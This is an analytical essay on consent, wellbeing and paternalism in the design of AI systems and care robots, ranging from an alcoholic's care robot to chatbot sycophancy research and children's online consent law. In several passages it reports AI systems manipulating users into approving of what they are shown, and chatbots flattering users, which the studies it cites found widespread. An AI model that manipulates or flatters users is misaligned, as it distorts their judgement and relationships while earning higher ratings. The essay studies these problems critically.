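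The guarantee depends on the action shifting all ratings equally. It fails for actions that specifically raise their own ratings, which Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions". Showing Bob conspiracy theories is such an action, because it makes him approve of being shown more. The method also assumes that the supervisor rates actions accurately, including ones the system never took. In the experiment, another trained network supplied the ratings, so the results provide little evidence about how well people would do this.

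A later method, *MONA* (2025), trains a system to look only one step ahead and relies on an overseer's approval to account for longer-term effects. This removes the incentive to plan manipulation over many steps, but the system can still learn to cheat within a single step, and one misleading question may be enough to get someone's agreement.

### What would make a yes worth more?

Neutral presentation would help most in the example of the 200 people, but it is hard to tell whether wording is neutral. A designer could test this by asking some users whether the agent may post a picture and others whether it should keep the picture private. If many more people permit posting under one wording than the other, at least one of the wordings is steering them. Shorter, slower messages would also help, although the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues restricted in this way still persuaded people about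 as well as champion debaters.

Warning people is less promising. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that people may be unable to resist a robot's social signals even when they understand them, just as they grow attached to film characters they know are fictional. In one experiment they describe, a robot got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own.

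Time to reconsider lets some of the persuasion wear off. Suppose that, of the 165 people who said yes to the pressing question, half of the 70 who wouldn't endorse the plan withdraw within a week and everyone else stands by their answer. Then 73 percent of those still saying yes would endorse the plan, up from 58 percent but still well short of 90 percent. The persuasion experiments don't show how much of the effect fades in a week, and the delay would achieve little if the agent kept arguing during it.

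Reversible steps let people reconsider their consent once they have seen the result. For example, Alice's agent could show the picture to friends for a week before making it public. But reversing a step doesn't reverse its effect on what someone wants. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he won't want to turn them off, even though he can.

An independent adviser can notice things Bob has stopped noticing. The adviser should have nothing to gain from Bob's agreement. A second AI trained on the same kind of user ratings might share the first one's faults. People won't consult an adviser about small matters such as a holiday photograph, so this remedy suits large or irreversible decisions.

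None of these measures makes the two sides equal, but consent may not require that. Kukla (2021), in *A Nonideal Theory of Sexual Consent*, argues that virtually no sex would be consensual if real consent required full autonomy, and that when people's autonomy is limited, their consent needs support from things like trust, safety and the ability to leave. A user who can switch her agent off, move her files to another company and ask a friend for advice is much better placed to refuse than one who relies on the agent for all her advice.

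## What should a system do when a request is bad for the person who makes it?

In 2015 the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank that studies robot design and policy, ran a poll about a 68-year-old alcoholic called Emma. She is too frail to cook or fetch things, so a care robot does these jobs for her at home. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking before her health gets worse. The think tank asked respondents whether the robot should fetch her a drink when she tells it to. A companion case was about Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old who cannot move the right side of his body after a stroke and wants junk food.

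*Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015) reports a poll of 325 people, whose answers depended heavily on who owned the robot. More than three quarters said a robot should at least sometimes obey a patient who owned it. Fewer than half said so if somebody else owned it, such as a hospital or a worried relative. Almost half of those who said the robot should always obey a patient who owned it said it should never obey one who didn't. But respondents split evenly when the pollsters asked them directly whether ownership should matter.

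The poll in Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision making of a care robot* was open to any reader of the site, so its percentages are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. But the same people answered both versions, so a difference in respondents doesn't explain why the answers changed with ownership. Nor does the harm to Emma, since the drink is equally bad for her whoever paid for the robot. Perhaps respondents took ownership as a clue to the robot's job, and saw a robot she bought as a servant and one a hospital lent her as a nurse.

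Emma's consent doesn't settle the matter, because it permits the robot to bring the drink without obliging it to.

### What would be good for Emma?

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorts theories of wellbeing into three families, each of which explains Emma's problem differently.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and freedom from pain make a life go well. The drink gives Emma an hour of ease but will probably cause her more suffering later through illness, so the conflict is between how she will feel tonight and how she will feel next year. If she had a month to live, the drink might, on their view, do her more good than harm.

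Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. Suppose Emma wants the drink but also wants to be well enough to attend her granddaughter's wedding in June. These desires conflict, and it isn't obvious that the stronger one should win. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes people wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which they can always get. Someone who took it would satisfy a strong desire every day for the rest of his life, but few people would think the drug had made his life better. Parfit suggested that a desire theorist could avoid implying that it had by counting only desires about how one's life goes as a whole. On that version, Emma's desire to attend the wedding probably outweighs her desire for the drink.

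Economists have often inferred what people want from their choices and treated getting it as a proxy for their welfare. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes how AI developers adopted this approach and why critics distrust it. People's preferences can rest on false information or adapt to what their circumstances allow.

Informed-desire theorists therefore ask what Emma would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly. This works well if she mistakenly believes that sherry is good for the heart. It works less well if she already knows everything her doctor knows and still wants the drink, because it is unclear whether the idealised Emma keeps the craving. She may still want the drink if she keeps it, and if she loses it, the theory leaves out the craving that makes Emma's situation hard.

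Objective-list theorists hold that some things, typically including health, friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, Emma can be wrong about her own good even when she is fully informed. But many lists also include control over one's own life, and if so, a robot that overrules her also does her some harm. Someone also has to write the list, and many customers of a company that sells robots in fifty countries will disagree with it.

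A designer's choice of theory affects what the robot needs to find out. It might track Emma's mood over several months, ask about her plans for the summer, explain the medical facts and ask her again, or read her medical record. Each of these would itself be an intrusion if she hadn't agreed to it.

### May anyone overrule her?

People who agreed that the drink was bad for Emma could still disagree about whether to stop her. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Others may reason or plead with her, but then they must leave the choice to her. Mill thought that people usually know their own circumstances better than officials do, and that they develop a character of their own partly by making choices.

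Mill thought that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. Once the man knows of the danger, he may cross. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to reflect, which would cover some requests made while drunk.

Joel Feinberg developed this into what is now called soft paternalism, which permits interference only when a choice isn't sufficiently informed or voluntary. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he imagined a patient who asks a doctor for a drug that will harm him. If the patient wrongly believes the drug is safe, the doctor can refuse without overruling anything the patient really chose. If the patient knows about the harm and thinks the pleasure is worth it, a soft paternalist has to respect his choice. Feinberg also set a higher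 standard of voluntariness for choices whose harm is graver or harder to reverse, much as Buchanan and Brock do for capacity.

Emma's case is difficult for a soft paternalist because addiction weakens her control without removing it. She may wait until the evening to drink, hide the bottle before her daughter visits, and stop for a week when she has a reason to. The robot would have to judge how voluntary tonight's request is, and it could easily treat the request as involuntary just because it is unwise. It would then overrule every unwise choice, including the voluntary ones that soft paternalism is supposed to respect.

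Hard paternalists would interfere even with an informed and voluntary choice. Sarah Conly defends this view in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people are predictably bad at choosing the means to their own ends, so the state should sometimes prohibit choices that defeat those ends, such as smoking cigarettes. Her argument has some force here because Emma wants to see the wedding. But legislators debate a ban in public, apply it to everyone and can repeal it, and Emma has none of those protections when a robot in her kitchen makes up a rule just for her.

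In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose a gentler method: arranging people's options so that they tend to choose what is better by their own judgement, while keeping every option available and easy to choose. A cafeteria can put the fruit before the cake. Emma's robot could offer tea first, or pour a small glass unless she asks for a large one. But Emma judges differently at breakfast and at nine in the evening, and the designer has to decide which judgement to follow.

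A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can also value autonomy by counting people's control over their own lives as one of the results that matter. Such a person might defer to Emma's deepest aims instead of to a theory of what is good for her, and this would favour the wedding. Or they might defer to whatever she decides, even if she puts a weak present desire ahead of a strong future one, and this would favour the drink. They might also refuse her the drink for the sake of autonomy itself, if ten more years of addiction would leave her with less control over her life.

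The same reasoning would also justify pushing one man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people, because five people would then live the lives they chose instead of one. Anyone who thinks this is wrong needs a principle about what we may do to people, beyond the idea that autonomy is valuable. A consequentialist could still support a firm right to be left alone, because anyone who calculates the consequences case by case, including a robot that has known Emma for three weeks, will often get them wrong.

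Mill was writing about compulsion, and a robot that declines to fetch a drink doesn't compel anyone. But Emma can't get to the cupboard, so the robot's refusal has the same effect as a lock on the door, whereas a friend who won't buy her whisky leaves her free to buy it herself. Refusing may not protect her health either, since heavy drinkers who stop suddenly can have seizures. A robot that refuses on health grounds would need a doctor's plan for reducing her drinking safely, not just the advice to quit.

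### What is the robot's job?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that a system should follow standards suited to its role rather than start from its user's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. They accept that a system can sometimes serve the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. But when drift or an addictive environment changes what someone wants, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories, the system can't tell from the preferences alone whether to serve the old ones or the new ones.

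They suggest some standards for a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants, or apply what it learned in one setting to another without good reason. It helps her make informed decisions when choices are hard, without trying to optimise her life. It recognises that the values behind her requests can take priority over the requests themselves, and it allows those values to change. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade a user who wishes someone harm out of anger, and refuse to harm others directly.

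This approach helps explain the poll results. A barman will usually serve Emma, a butler will bring her what she asks for, and a nurse will follow the care plan, so it is reasonable to ask which of them the robot is replacing. But in many homes nobody has decided. Emma may think the robot is a butler, while her daughter, who paid for it, thinks it is a nurse. One respondent to the poll proposed that the patient and the doctor go through the robot's programming together, which would at least reveal the disagreement before Emma first asks for a drink.

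### Can more use mean less benefit?

Emma's doctor can test her liver, but a company that runs an app mostly sees what its users do, and tends to infer from this what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips, and refills it. The host could safely have refilled a bowl of salad, but the guest may love the chips or may have been hoping that someone would move them away.

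In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as the user's own. Take a man, Sam, who watches short videos. While his reflective side is interested, each video is worth *v* to him, and it takes up time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. His interest survives each video with probability *q*, so it lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. But each video also has a probability *p* of hooking his impulsive side, in which case he watches the next one whether or not he is still interested. After his interest ends, he therefore watches another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, and each of those costs him *W* and gives him nothing. For a visit as a whole,

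videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Let *v* be 3, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.9. The table shows what happens as the company makes its videos harder to stop watching.

| Chance that a video hooks him (*p*) | Videos watched per visit | Benefit to Sam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

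In the last row, a visit would leave Sam worse off by 4, so his reflective side keeps him away. A company that raises *p* for as long as viewing keeps rising will end up just short of that point, where his visits are longest and worth almost nothing to him. If the company had instead found better videos, which held his real interest for 19 videos on average without hooking him, he would also watch 19, but his benefit would be 38 instead of 11. The company couldn't distinguish the two cases by the length of his visits.

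Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only what is good for its users, so in their model all the harm comes from the company misreading users' behaviour. They also assume that Sam can estimate what a visit is worth and stay away if it isn't worthwhile. Someone less able to judge this might keep visiting even when it leaves them worse off.

The model shows that such a gap is possible, but measuring it takes an experiment. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override them immediately. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78 percent set limits that restricted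 their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Use in this group was 22 minutes a day (16 percent) lower over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks.

A limit of this kind is a precommitment, an instruction a person gives now to bind their later choices. People who will pay for a precommitment evidently don't trust their later choices to reflect what they want.

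In a second treatment, participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that scrolling is partly a habit. Using an economic model and the results of both treatments, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use.

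Individuals vary widely around that average. In a policy brief on the same experiment, also called *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott and colleagues attribute less than 10 minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22 percent of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent had expressed no wish to change the time they spent on their phones. An app that cut everyone off after an hour would help some of these people and annoy many others.

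The effects on how people felt were much smaller than the effects on use. The payments raised an overall measure of subjective wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Neither treatment detectably changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. A desire theorist will see a much larger gap between choice and wellbeing in these results than a hedonist will. The surveys measured the effects after at most six weeks of reduced use, so larger changes could take longer to appear. The participants had also volunteered and set their limits with guidance from the surveys, so a limit hidden in a settings menu would probably achieve less.

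### Is it enough to ask people what they want?

One remedy is to rely on what people say they want (their stated preferences) instead of what they click. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the site's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying or lingering. The users saw both sets mixed together and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

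Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement was a reasonable guide to what they wanted. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest ones. Across all topics, the tweets it chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

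Milli and colleagues then selected the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less abuse of the user's own side. They contained about as much abuse of the user's opponents. People may sincerely want a feed that never contradicts them, but such a feed probably isn't good for them or anyone else. The result is exploratory, and the roughly twenty tweets available for each selection may have included few civil ones from the other side.

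The problem is more acute with chatbots, because they can agree with each user individually. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that the writer behaved badly in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

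In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, in eight rounds of messages. Half the chatbots were flattering and half were not. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues published the final version of the work in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments on 2,405 people and the same conclusion.

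These experiments measured what people intended to do just after a conversation, not what they later did. Nobody heard the other party's story either, so some of the people who felt vindicated may have been right. Still, a company that asked its users which chatbot they preferred would have picked the flattering one. Asking Twitter users what they wanted corrected some of the faults of relying on their clicks, but asking chatbot users right after a conversation would reward flattery. A designer would learn more by asking a week later whether the conversation had helped, and perhaps whether the friends were speaking again.

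It is harder to tell whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable.

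But the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent with the chatbot. They allowed for how lonely people were at the start, yet someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot because of it. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but since everyone used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't rule out that the season or the holidays caused the change. With time spent held constant, people randomly assigned personal topics finished slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned to choose their own topics. A company that cut off heavy users on this evidence might take away something that was helping them.

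### What do OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models?

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, when an adult wants to do something legal that mainly endangers herself, the model should balance her safety against her autonomy, which includes a right to take risks. It can give her information and suggest a safer course, but the decision remains hers. Under the spec, models should also not flatter users, and in October 2025 OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

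Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, gives similar advice about legal activities that endanger only the user. Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. For the sake of users' long-term wellbeing, Claude should also not flatter them or try to maximise how much they use it. Whether a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable depends partly on whether she would endorse it on reflection, a test that is close to an informed-desire theory. The constitution also draws on common ideas of what it means to be good for someone, such as honesty and encouraging real connections with others, which look more like items on an objective list.

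If Emma asked a chatbot to order her some wine, both documents seem to favour placing the order, perhaps after a word of caution, unless she appeared to be in immediate danger. Anthropic's test of reflection gives slightly more reason to hesitate, because she may not endorse the order the next morning. Both companies have stricter rules for users under 18.

Both documents also let a business that builds a product on the model restrict what it does for users, so a hospital could forbid the robots it owns to serve alcohol. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should still tell a user what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that she can look for help elsewhere. Emma would then know that she had to telephone her daughter or a shop, which she wouldn't know if the robot pretended the bottle was empty.

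These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may not behave that way. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including some from both companies. Those models are now old, but the results are a reason to test for flattery instead of relying on a rule against it.

### Inform, ask, delay or decline

A system that thinks a request is bad for its user has more options than obeying and refusing.

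| Response | What Emma's robot might do | Who would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Remind her what the doctor said, then bring the drink | Mill; informed-desire theorists |
| Ask | Ask whether she still wants to be sober for the wedding | Soft paternalists; desire theorists who count aims for a whole life |
| Delay | Offer tea now and the drink in twenty minutes | Thaler and Sunstein, if she can easily insist |
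| Decline | Refuse, tell her so, and offer to call the doctor | Hard paternalists; soft paternalists, if the request isn't voluntary enough |

Informing Emma takes little effort and is compatible with nearly every theory, but information helps only people who lack it, and she has already heard the doctor's advice. If the robot repeats it with every glass, she will stop listening, just as programmers stop reading their agents' requests for approval.

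Asking Emma a question can do more, because her answer may show the robot which of her aims she still holds. The robot should ask a real question, and ask it only once. Refusing once or twice and then obeying, as one poll respondent suggested, would teach Emma to ask three times, and she might reasonably find it humiliating.

Delay is useful when a desire is strong but brief. It suits Sam, whose app could pause after his tenth video to give him time to reflect. It is less suited to a physical craving, which may grow while Emma waits, and it is no use if the robot's plan relies on her forgetting what she asked for. A delay she didn't choose also burdens her each time, even if she was going to have only one drink.

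Refusal needs the strongest justification, especially where the user has no other way to get what she wants. A robot that won't bring Emma a drink decides the matter for her, whereas someone whose chatbot won't flatter him about a quarrel can still ask his friends. The case for refusing is strongest if Emma herself asked the robot to refuse. She could agree with her doctor one morning on a plan for cutting down, and tell the robot to bring her only one glass each evening. If it then declined to bring a second, it would be following her own instruction. Even Mill might accept that, though he would be less comfortable if she said one night that she had changed her mind.

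## Can a child consent, and who may decide for them?

Mill exempted children from his rule against overruling people for their own good, and most laws on consent do the same. If Maya were twelve when she agreed to the holiday photograph, her parents could insist that Alice remove it, however well Maya had understood the request. If she were seventeen, she might reasonably tell them that the decision was hers. The law sets the point at which the decision passes from parent to child either at a fixed age or by assessing the individual child.

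### A birthday or a test?

In England, a 1969 statute lets people of 16 and 17 consent to medical treatment as adults do. A fixed age is easy to apply, and nobody can set it aside when they dislike a young person's decision. But it excludes some capable 15-year-olds and includes some 16-year-olds who aren't ready.

English courts added a test of maturity for younger children after a dispute about contraception. In 1980 the health department advised doctors that, in exceptional cases, they could prescribe contraceptives to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five daughters, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. The House of Lords rejected her claim in 1985 by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind on the matter.

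Lord Fraser was more cautious. He wanted the doctor to be satisfied that the girl understood the advice, that she would not agree to her parents knowing, that she would probably have sex anyway, that her health would probably suffer without treatment, and that treating her was in her best interests. Only the first condition concerns her abilities. A doctor who applies the whole list is also judging what will happen if he refuses to treat her.

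The test depends on the decision, as capacity does for adults. A girl of 13 may be able to agree to stitches but not to heart surgery. Passing the test doesn't make her decision final. In 1992 the Court of Appeal authorised treatment for a 16-year-old with anorexia who had refused it. Lord Donaldson compared consent to a flak jacket that protects the doctor from a lawsuit. The doctor needs only one, and can get it from the young person, a parent or a court. Because he held that other people could also consent, Lord Donaldson didn't need to claim that the patient was able to accept treatment but unable to refuse it. His position therefore differs from the asymmetry between accepting and refusing that Culver and Gert attacked, although the two look similar.

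Some American courts let mature minors make their own medical decisions. In 1987 Tennessee's Supreme Court adopted a rule that judges presume children under 14 lack the capacity to consent and those over 14 have it. Evidence about the particular child can overturn the presumption unless the child is under 7. Two years later the Illinois Supreme Court held that a 17-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia could refuse blood transfusions if there was clear and convincing evidence of her maturity. Many other states have no such general rule and let minors consent only to particular services, such as treatment for sexually transmitted infections.

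### The child's own yes

Doctors often treat children who are too young to decide alone but old enough to have a view. Since 1995, the American Academy of Pediatrics has recommended that doctors get a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, called assent. To seek assent, the doctor explains the illness in terms the child can follow, tells her what to expect, checks what she has understood and whether anyone is pressuring her, and asks if she is willing. If the doctor will treat her whatever she answers, he should tell her so instead of pretending to ask.

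US federal rules on research with children define assent as affirmative agreement, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. An ethics committee decides which children are capable of assenting, considering their age, maturity and psychological state. In 1977, a national commission proposed 7 as the usual starting age. One parent's permission is enough for low-risk studies and for those that may benefit the child directly. Riskier studies with no such benefit normally need permission from both parents.

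A child who is capable of assent can refuse to join a study that wouldn't benefit her, and her refusal is final. For example, a nine-year-old can turn down an extra blood sample that would only help researchers, even if her mother has signed the form. But the committee can let her parents' permission override her refusal when a study offers an important benefit she couldn't get elsewhere, such as a promising leukaemia drug available only in a trial.

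This distinction would be useful for software. If a company wants to train a model on a child's conversations, the benefit goes mainly to the company. By the standard of medical research, the child's refusal should therefore be final, even if her father has clicked "agree".

### What can children of different ages do?

Weithorn and Campbell (1982) asked 96 people, 24 each at ages 9, 14, 18 and 21, to make four imaginary treatment decisions about diabetes, epilepsy, depression and bedwetting. The 14-year-olds generally did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood less and reasoned less well, but mostly chose the same sensible treatments as everyone else, so an assessor who looked only at their choices would have missed the difference. All the participants were healthy, and none faced the consequences of their choices.

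Hein and colleagues (2014) interviewed 161 patients aged 6 to 18 in the Netherlands with the MacCAT-CR, the research version of the interview on the four abilities, and compared the scores with experts' judgements of each child's competence. Children under 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent, and those over 11.2 years probably were. The most accurate age cutoff was 10.4 years, which still misclassified 19 percent of the competent children and 16 percent of the others. The team later suggested that children should give their own consent to research from the age of 12, together with their parents.

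A clinician explained the study to these children, and they had no reason to hurry. Icenogle and colleagues (2019) studied judgement without such conditions, testing 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. On average, cognitive abilities such as working memory reached adult levels at about 16, but psychosocial maturity, which includes controlling impulses and resisting the urge to seek excitement, did so only after 18. Each person was tested once, so the study compared people of different ages and did not track how individuals changed over time.

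A common explanation is that the brain systems that respond to reward and emotion become very reactive around puberty, while those that support restraint develop gradually into the twenties. Psychologists dispute how separate these systems are. The effect of friends on teenagers' risk-taking is easier to demonstrate. Gardner and Steinberg (2005) had 306 people play a driving game alone or with friends watching. The 13- to 16-year-olds took many more risks with friends watching, while adults of 24 and over hardly changed.

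A 14-year-old girl who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis at five in the afternoon can probably make that decision for herself. She understands what she is doing, she isn't upset, and a poor answer may lose her a mark. The same girl may be much less able to judge at one in the morning after her boyfriend has left her, when the chatbot replies instantly and warmly and nobody else is awake. If it then offers to remember everything she tells it, or suggests that she send the boyfriend a long message, her agreement deserves less weight than it would have in the afternoon.

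None of these studies involved chatbots, so this is an inference. The chatbot can keep talking with her, since ending the conversation might leave her alone with her distress, but it can postpone until the next day anything that needs her consent. Any permission she gave in the afternoon should not cover what it proposes at night.

### What parents may decide

Someone must decide for children who cannot, and parents usually know the child best, care most about her and live with the consequences. Parents also have an interest in raising a family in their own way. When English courts settle a dispute about a child's upbringing, they put her welfare first. Few people would hold parents to that standard every day, because it would require them to give up a job or a night out whenever doing so would benefit the child even slightly. The paediatrician Douglas Diekema has argued that the state should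 overrule parents only when their decision puts a child at significant risk of serious harm.

Joel Feinberg proposed another limit in a 1980 essay, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*. A small child cannot yet use some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career, but other people can violate them before she is old enough to use them. Her parents hold these rights in trust and must not close off the choices she would otherwise have as an adult. Feinberg discussed the Amish families who won a 1972 US Supreme Court case over taking their children out of school at about 14. A child without further schooling could still become a farmer but would be unlikely to become an engineer. Claudia Mills replied that no upbringing keeps every future open. Years of violin practice, for example, prepare a child for one kind of life but leave less time to prepare for others. Feinberg's idea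 therefore works better as an objection to parents who permanently shut off large parts of life than as a guide to how a child should spend her free time.

For an AI system, the hardest cases arise when a child wants to keep something from their parents. Suppose a 15-year-old boy thinks he may be gay and his parents are hostile to homosexuality. Feinberg's argument supports letting him ask general questions in private, since whom he loves will be his own business for the rest of his life. His parents could still limit how late he uses the chatbot. An eight-year-old boy who asks about sex is less able to judge what he reads, and his parents have a stronger claim to decide how he learns.

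The answer is clearer in cases of abuse. If a girl asks whether what her stepfather does to her is normal, nobody can justify his authority over that conversation as a way of protecting her. A system should be able to tell her how to reach a helpline without asking him first. American research rules already address a similar problem by letting an ethics committee waive parental permission where it would not protect the child, as with neglected or abused children, provided that something else protects them.

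### How a parent agrees online

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) and the rule that carries it out protect children under 13. They apply to companies that aim a service at children or actually know they are collecting a child's personal information. The current text, in the eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, requires a company to tell a parent what it will collect, how it will use the information and who else may get it. With some exceptions, the company must then obtain "verifiable parental consent" before collecting anything. The parent can later inspect the information, stop its use and have the company delete it. A company may not require a child to disclose more information than is reasonably necessary to play a game.

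Under the amendments described in the Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), a parent can agree to the collection of a child's data and separately refuse its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Some companies and trade groups objected that a second request would cause "consent fatigue". The agency replied that separate consent helps parents make deliberate choices, and it let companies ask either during sign-up or later, when a child tries a feature that shares data. Companies have had to comply with most of the amendments since April 2026.

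The rule accepts any method "reasonably calculated", given available technology, to ensure that the person who consents is the child's parent. It lists the following methods.

| Accepted method | What it shows | Who else might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Signed form, by post, fax or scan | Somebody signed | A child who copies a signature |
| Card payment, with notice to the account holder | Somebody could use the card | A child who borrows it, until the holder sees the notice |
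| Phone or video call with trained staff | The caller seems adult | An older brother or a friend |
| Official identification checked against a database | The document is genuine | A child who has taken it from a drawer |
| Multiple-choice questions too hard for a 12-year-old in the household | The person knows a parent's history | An aunt or an older sister |
| Photo identification matched to a picture of the face | The adult is the person on the document | Any adult with identification |
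| Email or text message with a further confirmation | Somebody controls the address or telephone | A child with a second email account |

Companies can use an email or text message to obtain a parent's consent only if they don't disclose the child's information, so the rule requires stronger evidence when the risk is greater. Matching a face to a document is the most demanding check. The National Law Review's *FTC Approves New Selfie Verifiable Parental Consent Mechanism Under COPPA* describes how one company's software examines the fonts, holograms and tiny print on the parent's licence. The amended rule also requires trained staff to confirm that the photographs match. The Commission has been less willing to accept age estimates based on a person's face. Rattigan's *FTC Ruling on Proposed Facial Recognition Safe Harbor under COPPA* reports that it declined a 2023 application to use that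 method.

At best, these methods establish who the adult is, but none proves that the adult is the child's parent. A birth certificate would be better evidence, but it wouldn't show whether a court had since removed the parent's authority, and companies would hold even more sensitive documents. For most families, impostors are probably a smaller problem than parents who don't know what they are agreeing to. A mother who approves a request while distracted by cooking dinner passes every check in the table.

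Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets 16 as the default age at which children can consent to the use of their data, and lets each country lower it to as little as 13. Germany has kept 16, France chose 15 and Belgium 13. Below that age, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check. The article covers only online services offered directly to a child, and only when the company relies on consent as its legal ground for using the data, rather than on another ground such as its legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has advised that an email to the parent may be enough when the risk is low, and that companies may need more proof when it is high.

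The GDPR and COPPA differ most for a child in danger at home. Under a recital to the GDPR, a parent's consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. COPPA lets a company collect a child's name and contact details without prior consent to protect the child's safety, but the company must still make reasonable efforts to notify a parent, who can then refuse the use of those details and demand their deletion. Notifying a parent and giving them this control makes little sense if that parent is the danger.

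COPPA also makes no provision for the child's own assent, even when a company wants to keep an 11-year-old's conversations. Some states do let teenagers consent for themselves. The National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* describes an Arkansas law under which either a teenager or a parent can consent to the use of the teenager's data, and a New York law that generally requires the teenager's own informed consent for any use that isn't strictly necessary.

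### The CHATBOT Act

In April 2026 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that would extend parental consent requirements to everyone under 18. Under the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a child under 13 could use a general-purpose chatbot only through a family account, which a parent controls. A teenager could open an ordinary account with a parent's verifiable consent, and the parent could choose to add a family account. The bill would exempt educational products and chatbots limited to a narrow purpose, such as customer service.

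A parent with a family account could limit the child's time, switch off notifications, rewards and purchases, and decide how long the chatbot remembers what the child has typed. The parent could also read a full record of the child's conversations and get an alert if the child tried to evade the controls. Every setting would start at its most protective level. For a teenager without a family account, some of these settings, including the time limit, would be fixed at that level. The April text gives no figure for the most protective time limit, which, read literally, could be zero. A parent who wanted to relax the limit would need a family account, which would also give them access to the conversations.

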